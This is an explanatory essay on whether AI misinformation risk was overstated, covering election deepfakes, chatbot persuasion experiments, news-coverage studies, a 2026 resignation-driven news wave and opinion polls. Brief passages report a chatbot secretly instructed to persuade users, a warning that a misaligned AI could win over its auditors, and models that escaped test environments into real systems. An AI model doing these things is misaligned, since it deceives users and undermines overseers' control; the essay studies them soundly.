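The Forum warned that false information could discredit newly elected governments and lead to violence or, in extreme cases, the collapse of states. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI use in that year's elections around the world, collected by the magazine WIRED, and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. The most common honest use was in campaigning. Candidates or their supporters used AI to campaign in 22 cases, and in 19 of those they apparently wanted to improve their materials rather than mislead voters. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a cloned voice to read out what he typed.

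"We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes. Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem" estimated what each of the 39 deceptive cases would have cost to produce without AI, such as by hiring a voice actor or video editor, and found that none would have cost more than a few hundred dollars. The News Literacy Project, which catalogued false claims about the American election, found conventional fakes seven times as often as AI-made ones. In one conventional fake from India, somebody cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory.

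Kapoor and Narayanan attributed this to demand. People accept false stories that suit what they already think, so a crude fake works well enough, and extra fakes compete for the same small group of eager partisans. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) instead finds that influencers, political consultants and other creators make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote their own side, because hidden deception could bring legal penalties and damage their reputations. Better tools should change little if demand is the limit, but if fear of these consequences is holding creators back, deception could increase wherever they can stay anonymous or penalties weaken.

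Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) reached a similar conclusion by counting viral cases. According to Europarabct, they found 16 in the British general election and 11 in the European and French elections combined. Stockwell, of CETaS, told Parliament that the centre had found no conclusive evidence of a meaningful effect on any election result in 2024. The volume was low, and the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them. UKTN's *AI content amplified harmful narratives in year of elections, report claims* (2024) reports the same finding for the American presidential election.

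These studies are better at ruling out a flood of fakes than at measuring small effects. Lists of known cases miss fakes that nobody detected and many that people shared in private messages, although a longer list kept by the German Marshall Fund still had only 133 entries. A count of viral posts cannot show how many votes they changed. Stockwell thought local elections were more exposed, because their voters may be more open-minded and fewer fact-checkers watch them. Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted before 2024 that AI would not cause a misinformation apocalypse. The result supports their theory, but having made the prediction gave them a reason to welcome that result.

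Still, the large disaster did not happen. The risk that AI-generated lies could overturn elections was also speculative, although Gomez and others had presented misinformation as an immediate danger and contrasted it with a speculative one.

### Why fraud is different

Lewis, the CSIS analyst who compared AI warnings to failed predictions of famine, could now cite election deepfakes as another false alarm. But the reasons that alarm was false don't apply to fraud. A political lie can be crude because its audience wants to believe it, whereas a swindler has to convince someone who would rather keep the money, so a more realistic video should help. A swindler can also profit from a few victims, while a propagandist needs a large audience. Kapoor and Narayanan made part of this argument. Four of their 78 cases were financial scams that used politicians' faces, and they called scams "a different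 problem" with different remedies.

The AI Incident Database, a volunteer collection of news reports about AI mishaps, gives a rough view of the trends. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, published in TIME, Booth (2026) reported that entries rose by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. A group including Simon Mylius, an MIT-affiliated researcher, used a language model to sort the entries by type. Reports of AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025, but reports of malicious people using AI, particularly to run scams or spread disinformation, had grown eightfold since 2022.

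The category that includes misinformation fell, while the one that includes disinformation grew. A writer who treats the two words as synonyms could cite the same database as evidence that the problem is shrinking or growing rapidly.

There are reasons to be cautious about both trends. The database depends on what journalists choose to cover, and Daniel Atherton, one of its editors, said the overall rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. The researchers have not fully validated the automatic sorting. The database also merges all reports of one event into a single entry, which suits a car crash better than continuous abuse. In the weeks around New Year 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok were generating an estimated 6,700 sexualised images an hour, and the governments of Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot. An episode like that may add very little to a count of incidents. Mylius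 defended worrying about misinformation on related grounds, saying that its harms are hard to see in any one incident and add up slowly.

### What chatbots can talk people into

Most of the 2024 evidence concerns images, recordings and videos that people shared. Chatbots that argue with one person at a time are a different technology, and the evidence on their effects differs too.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing leading AI models with human persuaders, with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the main design, British participants rated a policy statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change in a control group who had chatted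 about something non-political.

The AI systems moved people by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for crowd workers picked at random, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 8.3 for 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters did worse than the AI even though they had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight paid hours and could win up to £1,000. Practising against the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results.

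Speed explains much of the advantage. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message in under a second, whereas debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it only tied with the coached debaters. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted and about 12 when slowed down. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell when a partner was making things up. This links persuasion to misinformation, because extra claims help a fast writer persuade whether or not they are true.

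In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7. But when the researchers contacted participants from the opinion experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

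This evidence measures how persuasive a chatbot is when someone sits down to argue with it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used an ordinary version, while others used one with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. A third group used the ordinary version and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

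The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support by about 1 percentage point, with an uncertainty range that includes zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. These figures are shares of people supporting the policy, so they aren't comparable with points on Hackenburg's 100-point scale. On a finer scale built from three questions, the covert effect was small but statistically significant, at roughly a tenth of the open conversation's.

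One reason is that the chatbot rarely had an opportunity to raise basic income. It did so in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw it do so, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. The other reason is that its covert remarks were weak. They came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open argument, and people whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many chances were no more persuaded. These people also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

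Together the two studies separate how much a conversation persuades a voter from how many voters have one. If one voter in 20 had an open conversation, and support among those voters moved by 21 points, support across the whole electorate would move by about one point. That would be enough to decide a close vote if the shift lasted until polling day and nobody was persuading voters the other way. Such conversations are rare at present. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that in late September 2026, weeks before the American midterm elections, only about 0.5 percent of American conversations with its chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting. They also list ways a determined company might build a more persuasive chatbot than theirs, such as training a model to persuade instead of only instructing it to.

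We can therefore conclude little about persuasion from the claim that AI misinformation is overstated. The claim was true of fake videos in 2024, and for now it seems true of secret persuasion through everyday chatbots. But it is false of open argument, where AI already beats the best people it has been tested against.

Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that an AI system whose goals conflict with its developers' could win over the people responsible for auditing it. The rarity of political conversations would not protect auditors, because their job is to read what the system writes. Gomez presented information harms as an alternative to the doomsday scenarios, but this information harm could help cause a loss of control.

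### Why misinformation got the emphasis

Familiarity may partly explain the focus on misinformation. The American election and the Brexit vote of 2016 made "fake news" a political subject, so editors and officials had a category ready when AI began producing false content. Kapoor and Narayanan show that people raised the same alarm when OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019, before the 2020 American election, and when Meta released a model openly in 2023. In 1912, American legislators considered a bill against editing photographs of people without their consent. But familiarity alone cannot explain why the Forum's experts ranked misinformation first when they did, because they had ranked it only 16th a year earlier, well after 2016. The spread of generative AI and the approach of the 2024 elections fit the timing better.

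Vivid examples probably helped. UK Election Analysis' *The AI election that wasn't* describes a Turing Institute survey in which only about 6 percent of people recalled seeing a political deepfake, yet over 90 percent were concerned that deepfakes could increase distrust or manipulate opinion. Most of those concerned must have got the concern from something other than their own encounters, most likely news reports, although the survey did not test that. The Biden call was widely reported, and PolitiFact observed that it stood out partly because nobody repeated it. In 2023, the only comparable examples of loss of control were in films.

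Some critics suspect that journalists exaggerate the problem because false information threatens their own trade. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Mindless Reply* (2024) describes a press that "panicked" over a Republican advertisement made with AI. *Generative Propaganda* offers some indirect evidence too, since it found less deception than journalists and fact-checkers had expected. But their mistake doesn't show self-interest, because people who spend their working days exposing fakes could easily overestimate how common they are.

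The best-supported reason is timing. In the Forum's own figures, experts ranked misinformation far above AI's other dangers over the next two years, but almost level with them over the next ten.

Misinformation also has remedies that officials already know how to use. The Federal Communications Commission, for example, had been enforcing rules against deceptive robocalls for years before the Biden call, whether or not the caller used AI. In 2023, no regulator had a tested procedure for an AI system that resisted correction. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that blaming technology for political lies is comforting because it makes a deep social problem look solvable, though nobody has shown that this attracted politicians to the issue.

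## What news coverage of AI risk contains

The World Economic Forum's rankings record experts' survey responses, but the first premise of the neglect argument is about journalism. The premise is that news coverage treats loss of control as science fiction and puts misinformation and similar harms first. These are separate claims, since a newspaper could do one without the other. Testing either claim requires reading many articles and recording their contents consistently.

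### Three newspapers before ChatGPT

Social scientists call this method content analysis. Researchers choose a sample of articles and write a codebook, a list of questions with definitions, which trained readers called coders answer for every article. Several coders read some of the same articles separately, to check that the answers depend on the article rather than on who read it. A common measure of their agreement is Krippendorff's alpha:

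α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

If two coders disagree on 4 articles in 100, and guessing would have produced 32 disagreements, alpha is 1 − 4/32, or 0.875. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the coders did no better than chance.

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) applied the method to the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Three graduate students coded 208 articles with AI as a central topic, and intercoder reliability (alpha) was generally above 0.80. The articles date from July 2021 to June 2022, so the study describes coverage before ChatGPT even though it was published in 2026.

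The most common complaint about AI in those papers, found in 53 percent of the articles, was that it did not work well enough. Worries about power and regulation appeared in 27 percent and bias or inequality in 25 percent. Fake news and deepfakes, and unforeseen risks or a "run-away train", each appeared in 9 percent, or about 19 articles. Mass unemployment appeared in only five articles, and a threat to humanity's existence in only a few.

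Misinformation therefore ranked well below first. The evidence better supports the other half of the premise. The words "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, and the articles that used them tended to criticise them as unrealistic and a source of hype. In one 2022 opinion piece, Gebru and Mitchell made a brief version of the distraction argument, urging engineers to stop claiming to create "über-intelligence" and calling the hype a distraction. But only a handful of articles used these words, so their criticism is weak evidence of how the press treated the idea.

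The choice of sources probably kept the tone mild. Of the 208 articles, 155 cited somebody from a company and eight cited an activist. Of the articles that cited only people with a stake in the product, 71 percent mainly described benefits. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, wrote more generally that reporting on AI tends to follow industry sources and often takes their claims at face value.

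### Thirty-one thousand articles

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model for most of the reading because human coders can manage only a few hundred articles. They searched GDELT, a database of online news, for English-language articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. After removing aggregators and press-release sites, they had 178,172 web addresses, from which they could download 31,252 articles.

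OpenAI's GPT-4o then classified 20,935 of these as describing some effect of AI on people or society, good or bad. It found negative effects in 12,385 articles, summarised each effect in a sentence, and sorted the 36,793 summaries into the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks. The researchers sorted 300 summaries themselves to check the model. Its average F1 score was 0.90 out of 1. F1 combines precision (the share of summaries put in a category that belong there) with recall (the share of summaries belonging in a category that were put there).

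Paywalls, sign-up walls and dead links prevented the download of articles from more than four-fifths of the addresses, so the study's sample leans towards free news. The *Guardian* supplied 38 percent of the British articles, and the *Jerusalem Post* 71 percent of the Israeli ones. Forbes, Fortune, Business Insider and CNBC together supplied 30 percent of the American articles, which must help explain why economic harms rank so high. If papers with paywalls write more about loss of control than free sites do, the study undercounts it, but the sample contains no evidence of whether they do.

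The choice of search terms also affects the sample, tilting it somewhat towards present harms. The 40 terms include "deepfake", "facial recognition", "predictive policing" and four for self-driving cars, but not "superintelligence" or "existential risk". Leaving those two out loses few articles about superintelligence, because nearly all of them also contain "artificial intelligence". But the narrower terms add articles about a particular deepfake or car crash that never use that phrase.

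These totals are the sums of the study's figures for the six countries. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because an article can count in several categories.

| Risk category | Articles | Share of the 12,385 |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 4,477 | 36% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4,099 | 33% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 2,494 | 20% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 2,366 | 19% |
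| Misinformation | 2,359 | 19% |
| Privacy and security | 1,850 | 15% |
| Human-computer interaction | 1,150 | 9% |

The article counts for misinformation and AI system safety differ by seven. Both labels are misleading, so the counts don't show that the press gave the two problems equal attention or that premise 1 is false.

The safety category includes AI systems that pursue their own goals, systems with dangerous capabilities, and systems whose decisions nobody can explain. It also includes the possible rights of AI and systems that fail to work, such as a driverless car that fails to detect a pedestrian. Stories about loss of control are therefore an unknown fraction of the 19 percent.

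The misinformation category is narrower than the usual meaning of the word, covering only false content that AI systems produce inadvertently and the general pollution of public information. Deliberate disinformation campaigns fall under malicious actors, along with fraud, cyberattacks, weapons and fake sexual images. Between 33 and 52 percent of articles belong to at least one of these two categories, depending on how much the categories overlap. False and deceptive content in the broad sense could therefore be the most common subject or well behind job losses and inequality.

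The overall ranking also depends heavily on the United States, which supplied 64 percent of the articles. Malicious actors and misuse came first in Britain, India, Australia and Israel. In Australia, misinformation also ranked above system safety, with 21.9 percent to 14.4 percent. System safety ranked higher in Israel, with 21.4 percent to 15.4 percent for misinformation, though the Israeli result mostly reflects one newspaper.

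One comparison in the study does support the premise. Misinformation ranked fifth of the seven categories in the news and seventh in the academic and official documents behind the MIT catalogue.

### Left, right and extinction

Allaham and colleagues also sorted the American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check. Misinformation appeared about equally often in articles from left-leaning outlets (21.6 percent) and right-leaning ones (20.8 percent). Malicious use was more common on the right (43.1 percent, compared with 36.2 percent on the left), as was discrimination (36.1 percent, compared with 24.9 percent on the left). Economic and environmental harms were more common on the left (36.7 percent, compared with 25.7 percent on the right).

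Left- and right-leaning outlets often covered different stories under the same risk label. Under discrimination, stories in right-leaning outlets included chatbots biased against conservatives and an image generator that drew America's founders as people of colour. Those in left-leaning outlets included mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour and a pregnant woman whom police arrested after a false facial-recognition match. Under AI system safety, left-leaning outlets wrote about weak guardrails and unreliable chatbots, while right-leaning ones wrote about AI that might "annihilate" humankind or escape human control. The researchers give these as examples and did not count them, and the right-leaning group contains only about 460 articles.

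*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a second study by the same team, does measure coverage of extinction. It examined English-language news from 27 countries over the same months and found negative effects of AI in 16,312 articles. It treats existential risk as a separate category, which includes loss of control and AI whose goals conflict with human interests.

Societal risks, mainly economic harm and deception, appeared in 50.6 percent of the articles, and legal and rights-related risks in 32.9 percent. Cognitive risks such as over-reliance on AI appeared in 14.2 percent, content safety risks in 8.3 percent, existential risk in 7.2 percent, and environmental risks in 1.9 percent. Deception and manipulation alone appeared in 18.5 percent, about two and a half times as many as existential risk. Right-leaning outlets again mentioned extinction most often, in 9.1 percent of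 their articles, compared with 6.8 percent for left-leaning outlets.

Existential risk ranks fifth of the six categories in that list, but the researchers began with twelve. They dropped six, including information risks and AI governance risks, because the model could not detect them reliably enough. Among all twelve, existential risk could rank anywhere from fifth to eleventh.

The 7.2 percent figure is also uncertain. Two human coders agreed almost perfectly on 1,060 summaries, with an alpha of 0.97, but GPT-4o scored an average F1 of only 0.60 against them. The researchers kept the categories in which the model found at least 70 percent of the cases, but for a few of these its precision was only in the low to mid sixties. If 100 summaries belong to such a category and the model finds 75 of them with a precision of 62.5 percent, it will put 120 summaries in the category, 45 of them wrongly,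 and overstate the total by a fifth.

Both studies drew on GDELT for the same 34 months and used nearly the same search words, so many of the same articles must appear in both. The second study therefore doesn't independently confirm the first.

Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* describes a study of British headlines from early 2023. The study found that headlines were often sensational and tended to warn of "impending dangers", while only 13 percent concerned helpful or otherwise positive uses of AI. This seems to point the other way, but a headline that warns of danger need not be about extinction. It could be about students cheating with ChatGPT.

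An average over 34 months can also hide a short burst of coverage. If existential risk appeared in 6 percent of articles in 32 of those months and in 27 percent in the other two, the average would still be 7.2 percent, assuming equal numbers of articles each month. People who remember frequent coverage of extinction in the spring of 2023 may therefore be right.

### More stories, smaller share

These studies report each topic's share of AI coverage, not how many stories about loss of control a person was likely to see. When AI coverage grows quickly, the share of stories about loss of control can fall even as their number rises.

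Suppose a group of outlets publishes a million stories a year on all subjects, and its coverage of AI quadruples.

| Invented figures | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stories about AI | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Stories about AI risk | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Stories about loss of control | 200 | 450 |
| AI risk as a share of AI news | 10% | 7.5% |
| Loss of control as a share of AI risk | 20% | 15% |
| Loss of control as a share of all news | 0.02% | 0.045% |

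The number of stories about AI risk has tripled, but their share of AI news has fallen by a quarter. Coverage of loss of control has more than doubled as a share of all news, but it has fallen as a share of AI risk coverage. Campaigners could therefore truthfully claim that press attention to loss of control has risen or that it has fallen, depending on which share they cite.

The right figure depends on the claim. Agenda setting concerns competition among national problems, so the share of all news matters. For the claim that misinformation has displaced loss of control in people's idea of what is wrong with AI, the share of AI risk stories matters. Premise 1 is mostly the second kind of claim.

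The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports of AI incidents, in which AI caused harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. According to the OECD, media coverage of incidents seems to be increasing but has fallen as a share of all AI news.

*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper that uses the monitor's data, divides these reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It tracks each theme's share of coverage over time and finds that some rose, some fell and some came and went. A theme's share can fall even when journalists report that harm more often, if reports on other themes increase faster.

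OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that since November 2024 the monitor has used language models, instead of older machine-learning methods, to determine which events count as incidents or hazards. Staff are still reclassifying the earlier records, so a jump or drop around that date could come from the new method. Out of about 1,000 AI events a day, the overview puts the number of incidents and hazards at around 10 in one place and 30 in another.

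The monitor also includes reports in which no AI system has done anything, if someone plausibly describes a future harm. In September 2026, for example, it logged *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* as a separate entry. A rise in entries may therefore mean more accidents or only more people talking about them.

### September 2026

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on the social network X that he was leaving Anthropic, after three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, for the Associated Press. His resignation set off the largest wave of news coverage yet about the risk of extinction from AI.

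Several current employees backed him within hours. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, posted that he put the chance of extinction above 10 percent and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) presented these statements with a note that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise", but also argued that it would be reckless not to take them seriously because the people giving them had seen unreleased models.

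Axios also published a list of well-known people's estimates of the odds of doom. Elon Musk had said about 20 percent, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei 10 to 25 percent, Geoffrey Hinton 10 to 20 percent, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy 99.99 percent. Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, called any number a wild guess and thought doom much less likely than nuclear war. These people were estimating different things. Axios pointed out that some mean extinction and others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society, and Amodei's figure was for a catastrophic outcome.

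Hubinger considered the risk from current models low and was worried about future systems that emerge when AI improves itself. This important qualification got less prominence than the number. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'* reported it below the headline.

Coxon's argument was hardly new, but his post drew far more views than earlier posts like it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared the post, which had passed 100 million views within days, with similar ones. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in 48 hours. Forlini reported more than 150 million views for Coxon's post by the afternoon of 10 September. The Associated Press wrote that his posts had reached over 100 million people,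 which differs from 100 million views because one person can account for several.

Lichtenberg gave two explanations for the difference. The first was recent events. Public opposition to data centres had grown during 2026, so many people already disliked the industry. In the months before the post, both companies had also disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the American government to support ways of pacing development. The second was an availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which people repeat a belief because it seems more plausible each time they hear it. A cascade can spread a true warning as well as a false one, so the number of views doesn't show whether Coxon was right or had better evidence than Leike.

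AI risk was the top story on the evening news of all three big American networks on 14 September, according to *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* (Bonilla, 2026). The article, published by NewsBusters, a conservative site that monitors the press for bias, accused ABC and NBC of echoing "hysterical fears". Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee's viral post* (2026) reported that the White House and critics of the industry were questioning the motives behind the warning. Five days later Fox News' *Networks embrace their latest form of panic* (2026) attacked the broadcasters for leading with doomsday while President Trump was calling fears of extinction a "hoax".

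Critics of the coverage have strong reason to exaggerate how much there was, and a few programmes are not a representative sample. But it is easy to check which story led an evening bulletin, and a critic would gain little by making that up.

Partisan coverage had also shifted. From 2022 to 2024, right-leaning outlets wrote about extinction more than left-leaning ones did, and NewsBusters itself supplied 116 of the right-leaning group's articles in the six-country study. In September 2026, the complaints about the subject came from conservative outlets. *Fox News* (Decoding Fox News, 2026), a newsletter post whose writer watched 20 hours of Fox News that week, described the channel as defending the AI industry. This is one unsympathetic viewer's summary, made without a codebook, but it fits what Fox News published. The shift is smaller than it looks, because the earlier studies counted how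 often outlets raised extinction, not whether they believed in it.

### Too few answers or the wrong story

In late September, the *Irish Times* columnist Hugh Linehan complained that the coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers" (*Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, 2026). According to a reader's letter in the same paper, *AI community overlooks philosophical assumptions, AI explains* (2026), he had argued in February that people who delight in scepticism and people who add to the "theatre of hyperbole" are often equally uninformed and want to use AI to talk about something else.

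In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, the American technology journalist Karl Bode (2026) argued that the press should have focused on corporate power and corruption instead of repeating a warning for which Coxon had given "zero evidence". In his view, reporters repeated it because doomsday stories attract readers without offending anyone powerful. He said they could have covered the Trump administration's dismissal of officials responsible for cybersecurity, technology companies that had dropped their climate goals, and automated decisions that harm workers and patients.

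| | Linehan | Bode |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | Coverage did not help readers decide whom to believe | Coverage spread a false claim and ignored present harms |
| Is the warning true? | Treats it as an open question | Treats it as already refuted |
| What better coverage would need | Answers that readers can use | Scrutiny of companies and government |

Bode's point about evidence is strong, and Philip Ball made it too. But the claim Bode described and rejected was that software had become conscious and was about to kill everyone. Coxon and Hubinger were talking about systems that do not exist yet, and Axios told its readers that nobody was warning of an imminent threat. If some outlets gave the impression Bode describes, his objection applies to their coverage and does not refute the researchers' claim.

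Bode also wrote that Coxon spoke up only after making a small fortune. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports Coxon's account that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Both accounts could be true if Bode meant salary or earlier earnings, but Bode gave no figure.

Linehan's complaint is harder to dismiss, and addressing it would require more of journalists. Readers needed to know what the escaped models had done, how researchers estimate the odds and what would change their minds. Bode would probably answer that asking those questions still lets the companies choose the subject. Reporters' reliance on industry sources, which Nielsen described, may explain why. Before ChatGPT, those sources mostly told reporters about benefits, and in 2026 the same kind of source told them about extinction.

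### Prominent and still dismissed

Some columnists remained sceptical despite the wave. On 19 September, Mark O'Connell (2026) of the *Irish Times* repeated the charge that apocalyptic ideas help the industry attract investment, in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*. In December, Jennifer O'Connell (2026) complained in the same newspaper that none of the people giving warnings can name a project or company to shut down. Her column, *AI warnings sound like a drunk on a street corner*, was responding to technology companies' call for the urgent adoption of new encryption standards, a warning that did propose a remedy.

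A study that classifies articles by subject would count both columns as coverage of AI risk. It would count Mark O'Connell's as coverage of existential risk, along with an article that took Coxon entirely seriously. The 27-country study's figure of 7.2 percent therefore mixes alarm, ridicule and neutral reporting in unknown proportions. A higher figure would not by itself mean that the press had stopped treating extinction as fiction.

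A search for the words "science fiction" could count people who warn about AI as critics of those warnings. The Daily Wire, a conservative site that dismissed the warnings as hysteria, quoted Coxon's Fox News interview, in which he said the technology was "basically out of science fiction". He meant that it was dangerous, not imaginary.

A codebook could separate the two by also asking whether an article presents loss of control as possible, impossible or disputed, and whether it names another harm as the one that really matters. The second question is closest to premise 1, because it would identify articles that treat misinformation as a reason to set loss of control aside. Allaham and colleagues asked neither question in either of their studies, and Vicsek and colleagues addressed similar questions only through the few articles that contained the word "superintelligence".

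The premise about prominence holds for freely available English-language news from 2022 to October 2024 if "similar harms" includes lost jobs, bias and fraud. It fails for the same outlets if misinformation in particular must rank first, and it is plainly false for American network news in September 2026. The evidence on dismissal covers three American newspapers in 2021 and 2022, plus opinion columns that are easy to find but that nobody has counted.

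The premise can't explain decisions made before Coxon's post, such as a foundation's 2024 budget or a legislature's 2025 vote. If coverage influenced those decisions, it was earlier coverage, in which extinction was a minor subject and the economy was a much larger one.

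## What the public fears, and how far coverage moves it

The second premise of the neglect argument is that coverage shapes what the public and officials think is important. The evidence on the public comes mostly from opinion polls, which measure at least four things: whether people agree that a risk exists, whether they are concerned about it, how they rank it against other risks, and whether they name it without prompting. The premise is about importance, so rankings and unprompted answers test it best. Headlines usually report agreement or concern, where the percentages are higher.

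### Four ways to ask

Public First, a London polling firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, within a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. The total of 63 percent measures only agreement that there is a risk, and someone who sees a moderate risk of extinction may not worry about it.

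Questions about concern get closer to how people feel, but they don't show which worry matters most, because people can be concerned about everything at once. Verasight's *What worries people about AI*, a survey of 1,519 people in September 2025, found 86 percent at least somewhat concerned about misinformation in AI output, 82 percent about job losses and 81 percent about bias.

Fewer people express concern about extinction on some questions of this kind. Between 18 February and 1 March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adult American citizens about the effects of technology in general. It found 84 percent very or somewhat concerned about misinformation and 83 percent about privacy, but only 41 percent about a technology ending the human race. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of American adults released on 30 September, found 73 percent concerned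 that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38 percent who were very concerned.

YouGov's 41 percent and Quinnipiac's 73 percent don't establish a rise in public fear, because the two questions are too different to compare. YouGov asked whether a technology *will* end the human race, while Quinnipiac asked whether AI *could potentially* threaten it, which is much easier to say yes to.

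Quinnipiac also asked which concerned people more, and 52 percent said humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent said autonomous AI agents doing so. If 73 percent are concerned about human survival and only 33 percent put autonomous agents first, at least 40 percent of Americans must be concerned about survival but not put agents first. Many of them may be thinking of somebody with a bioweapon. A newspaper that reports the 73 percent as fear of rogue AI is therefore misreading the poll.

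The closest comparison between concern about loss of control and concern about misinformation comes from Pew Research Center (2025), which surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025. Among those who rated AI's risks as high and gave their main reason in their own words, 18 percent mentioned damage to accurate information and 17 percent mentioned people's ability to control AI. Misinformation's lead over control in these answers was one point, compared with its 43-point lead over extinction in YouGov's list of concerns.

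Part of that difference is because control is a broader category than extinction. One man whose answer Pew counted under control wrote that society would be too slow to regulate AI, a concern that is more about legislators than machines. But others did have machines in mind. Eileen Yam of Pew told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a notable share of open-ended responses mentioned *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

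Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) asked 5,119 adults in February 2026 what type of AI first came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer at 29 percent, compared with 8 percent for robots and science fiction and 1 percent for scams.

### What moved, and when

Several other pollsters surveyed the public during the September wave. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans*, published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. It also reported that the public wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry after a week of warnings.

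In September 2026 polls, support for a pause depended heavily on the choices offered. Politico asked people to choose between pausing development and continuing it, and 48 percent chose the pause while 31 percent wanted to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent preferred to slow down. Campaigners for and against a pause could therefore each cite a poll accurately.

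To find out whether the wave changed opinion, we need the same question from before and after it, and few pollsters had one. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55 percent of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll in March said AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, up 11 points in a year. Trend tables from Quinnipiac University (2026) show a similar rise for education. Semafor reported that a poll by Bentley University and Gallup found another rise by the summer. On the speed of development, the closest match to a repeated question is between a Pew poll in February and an AP-NORC Center poll in October, which Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) covers.

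| Share of Americans who say | 2025 | 2026, before the wave | 2026, after the wave begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives (Quinnipiac) | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| AI will do more harm than good in education (Quinnipiac) | 54% | 64% | not asked again |
| AI does more harm than good (Bentley–Gallup) | 31% | nearly 40% | not asked again |
| AI is moving too fast (Pew, then AP-NORC) | no figure | 63% | 64% |

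Americans had clearly turned against AI, but mostly before Coxon's post. The two figures that were measured again later stayed about the same, despite the largest burst of coverage AI risk had ever received.

That counts against the view that coverage quickly moves opinion, but the questions in the table are about AI in general. The wave of coverage was about extinction, and fear of extinction could have risen while views of AI in daily life stayed the same. There is no earlier reading to compare with Quinnipiac's 73 percent.

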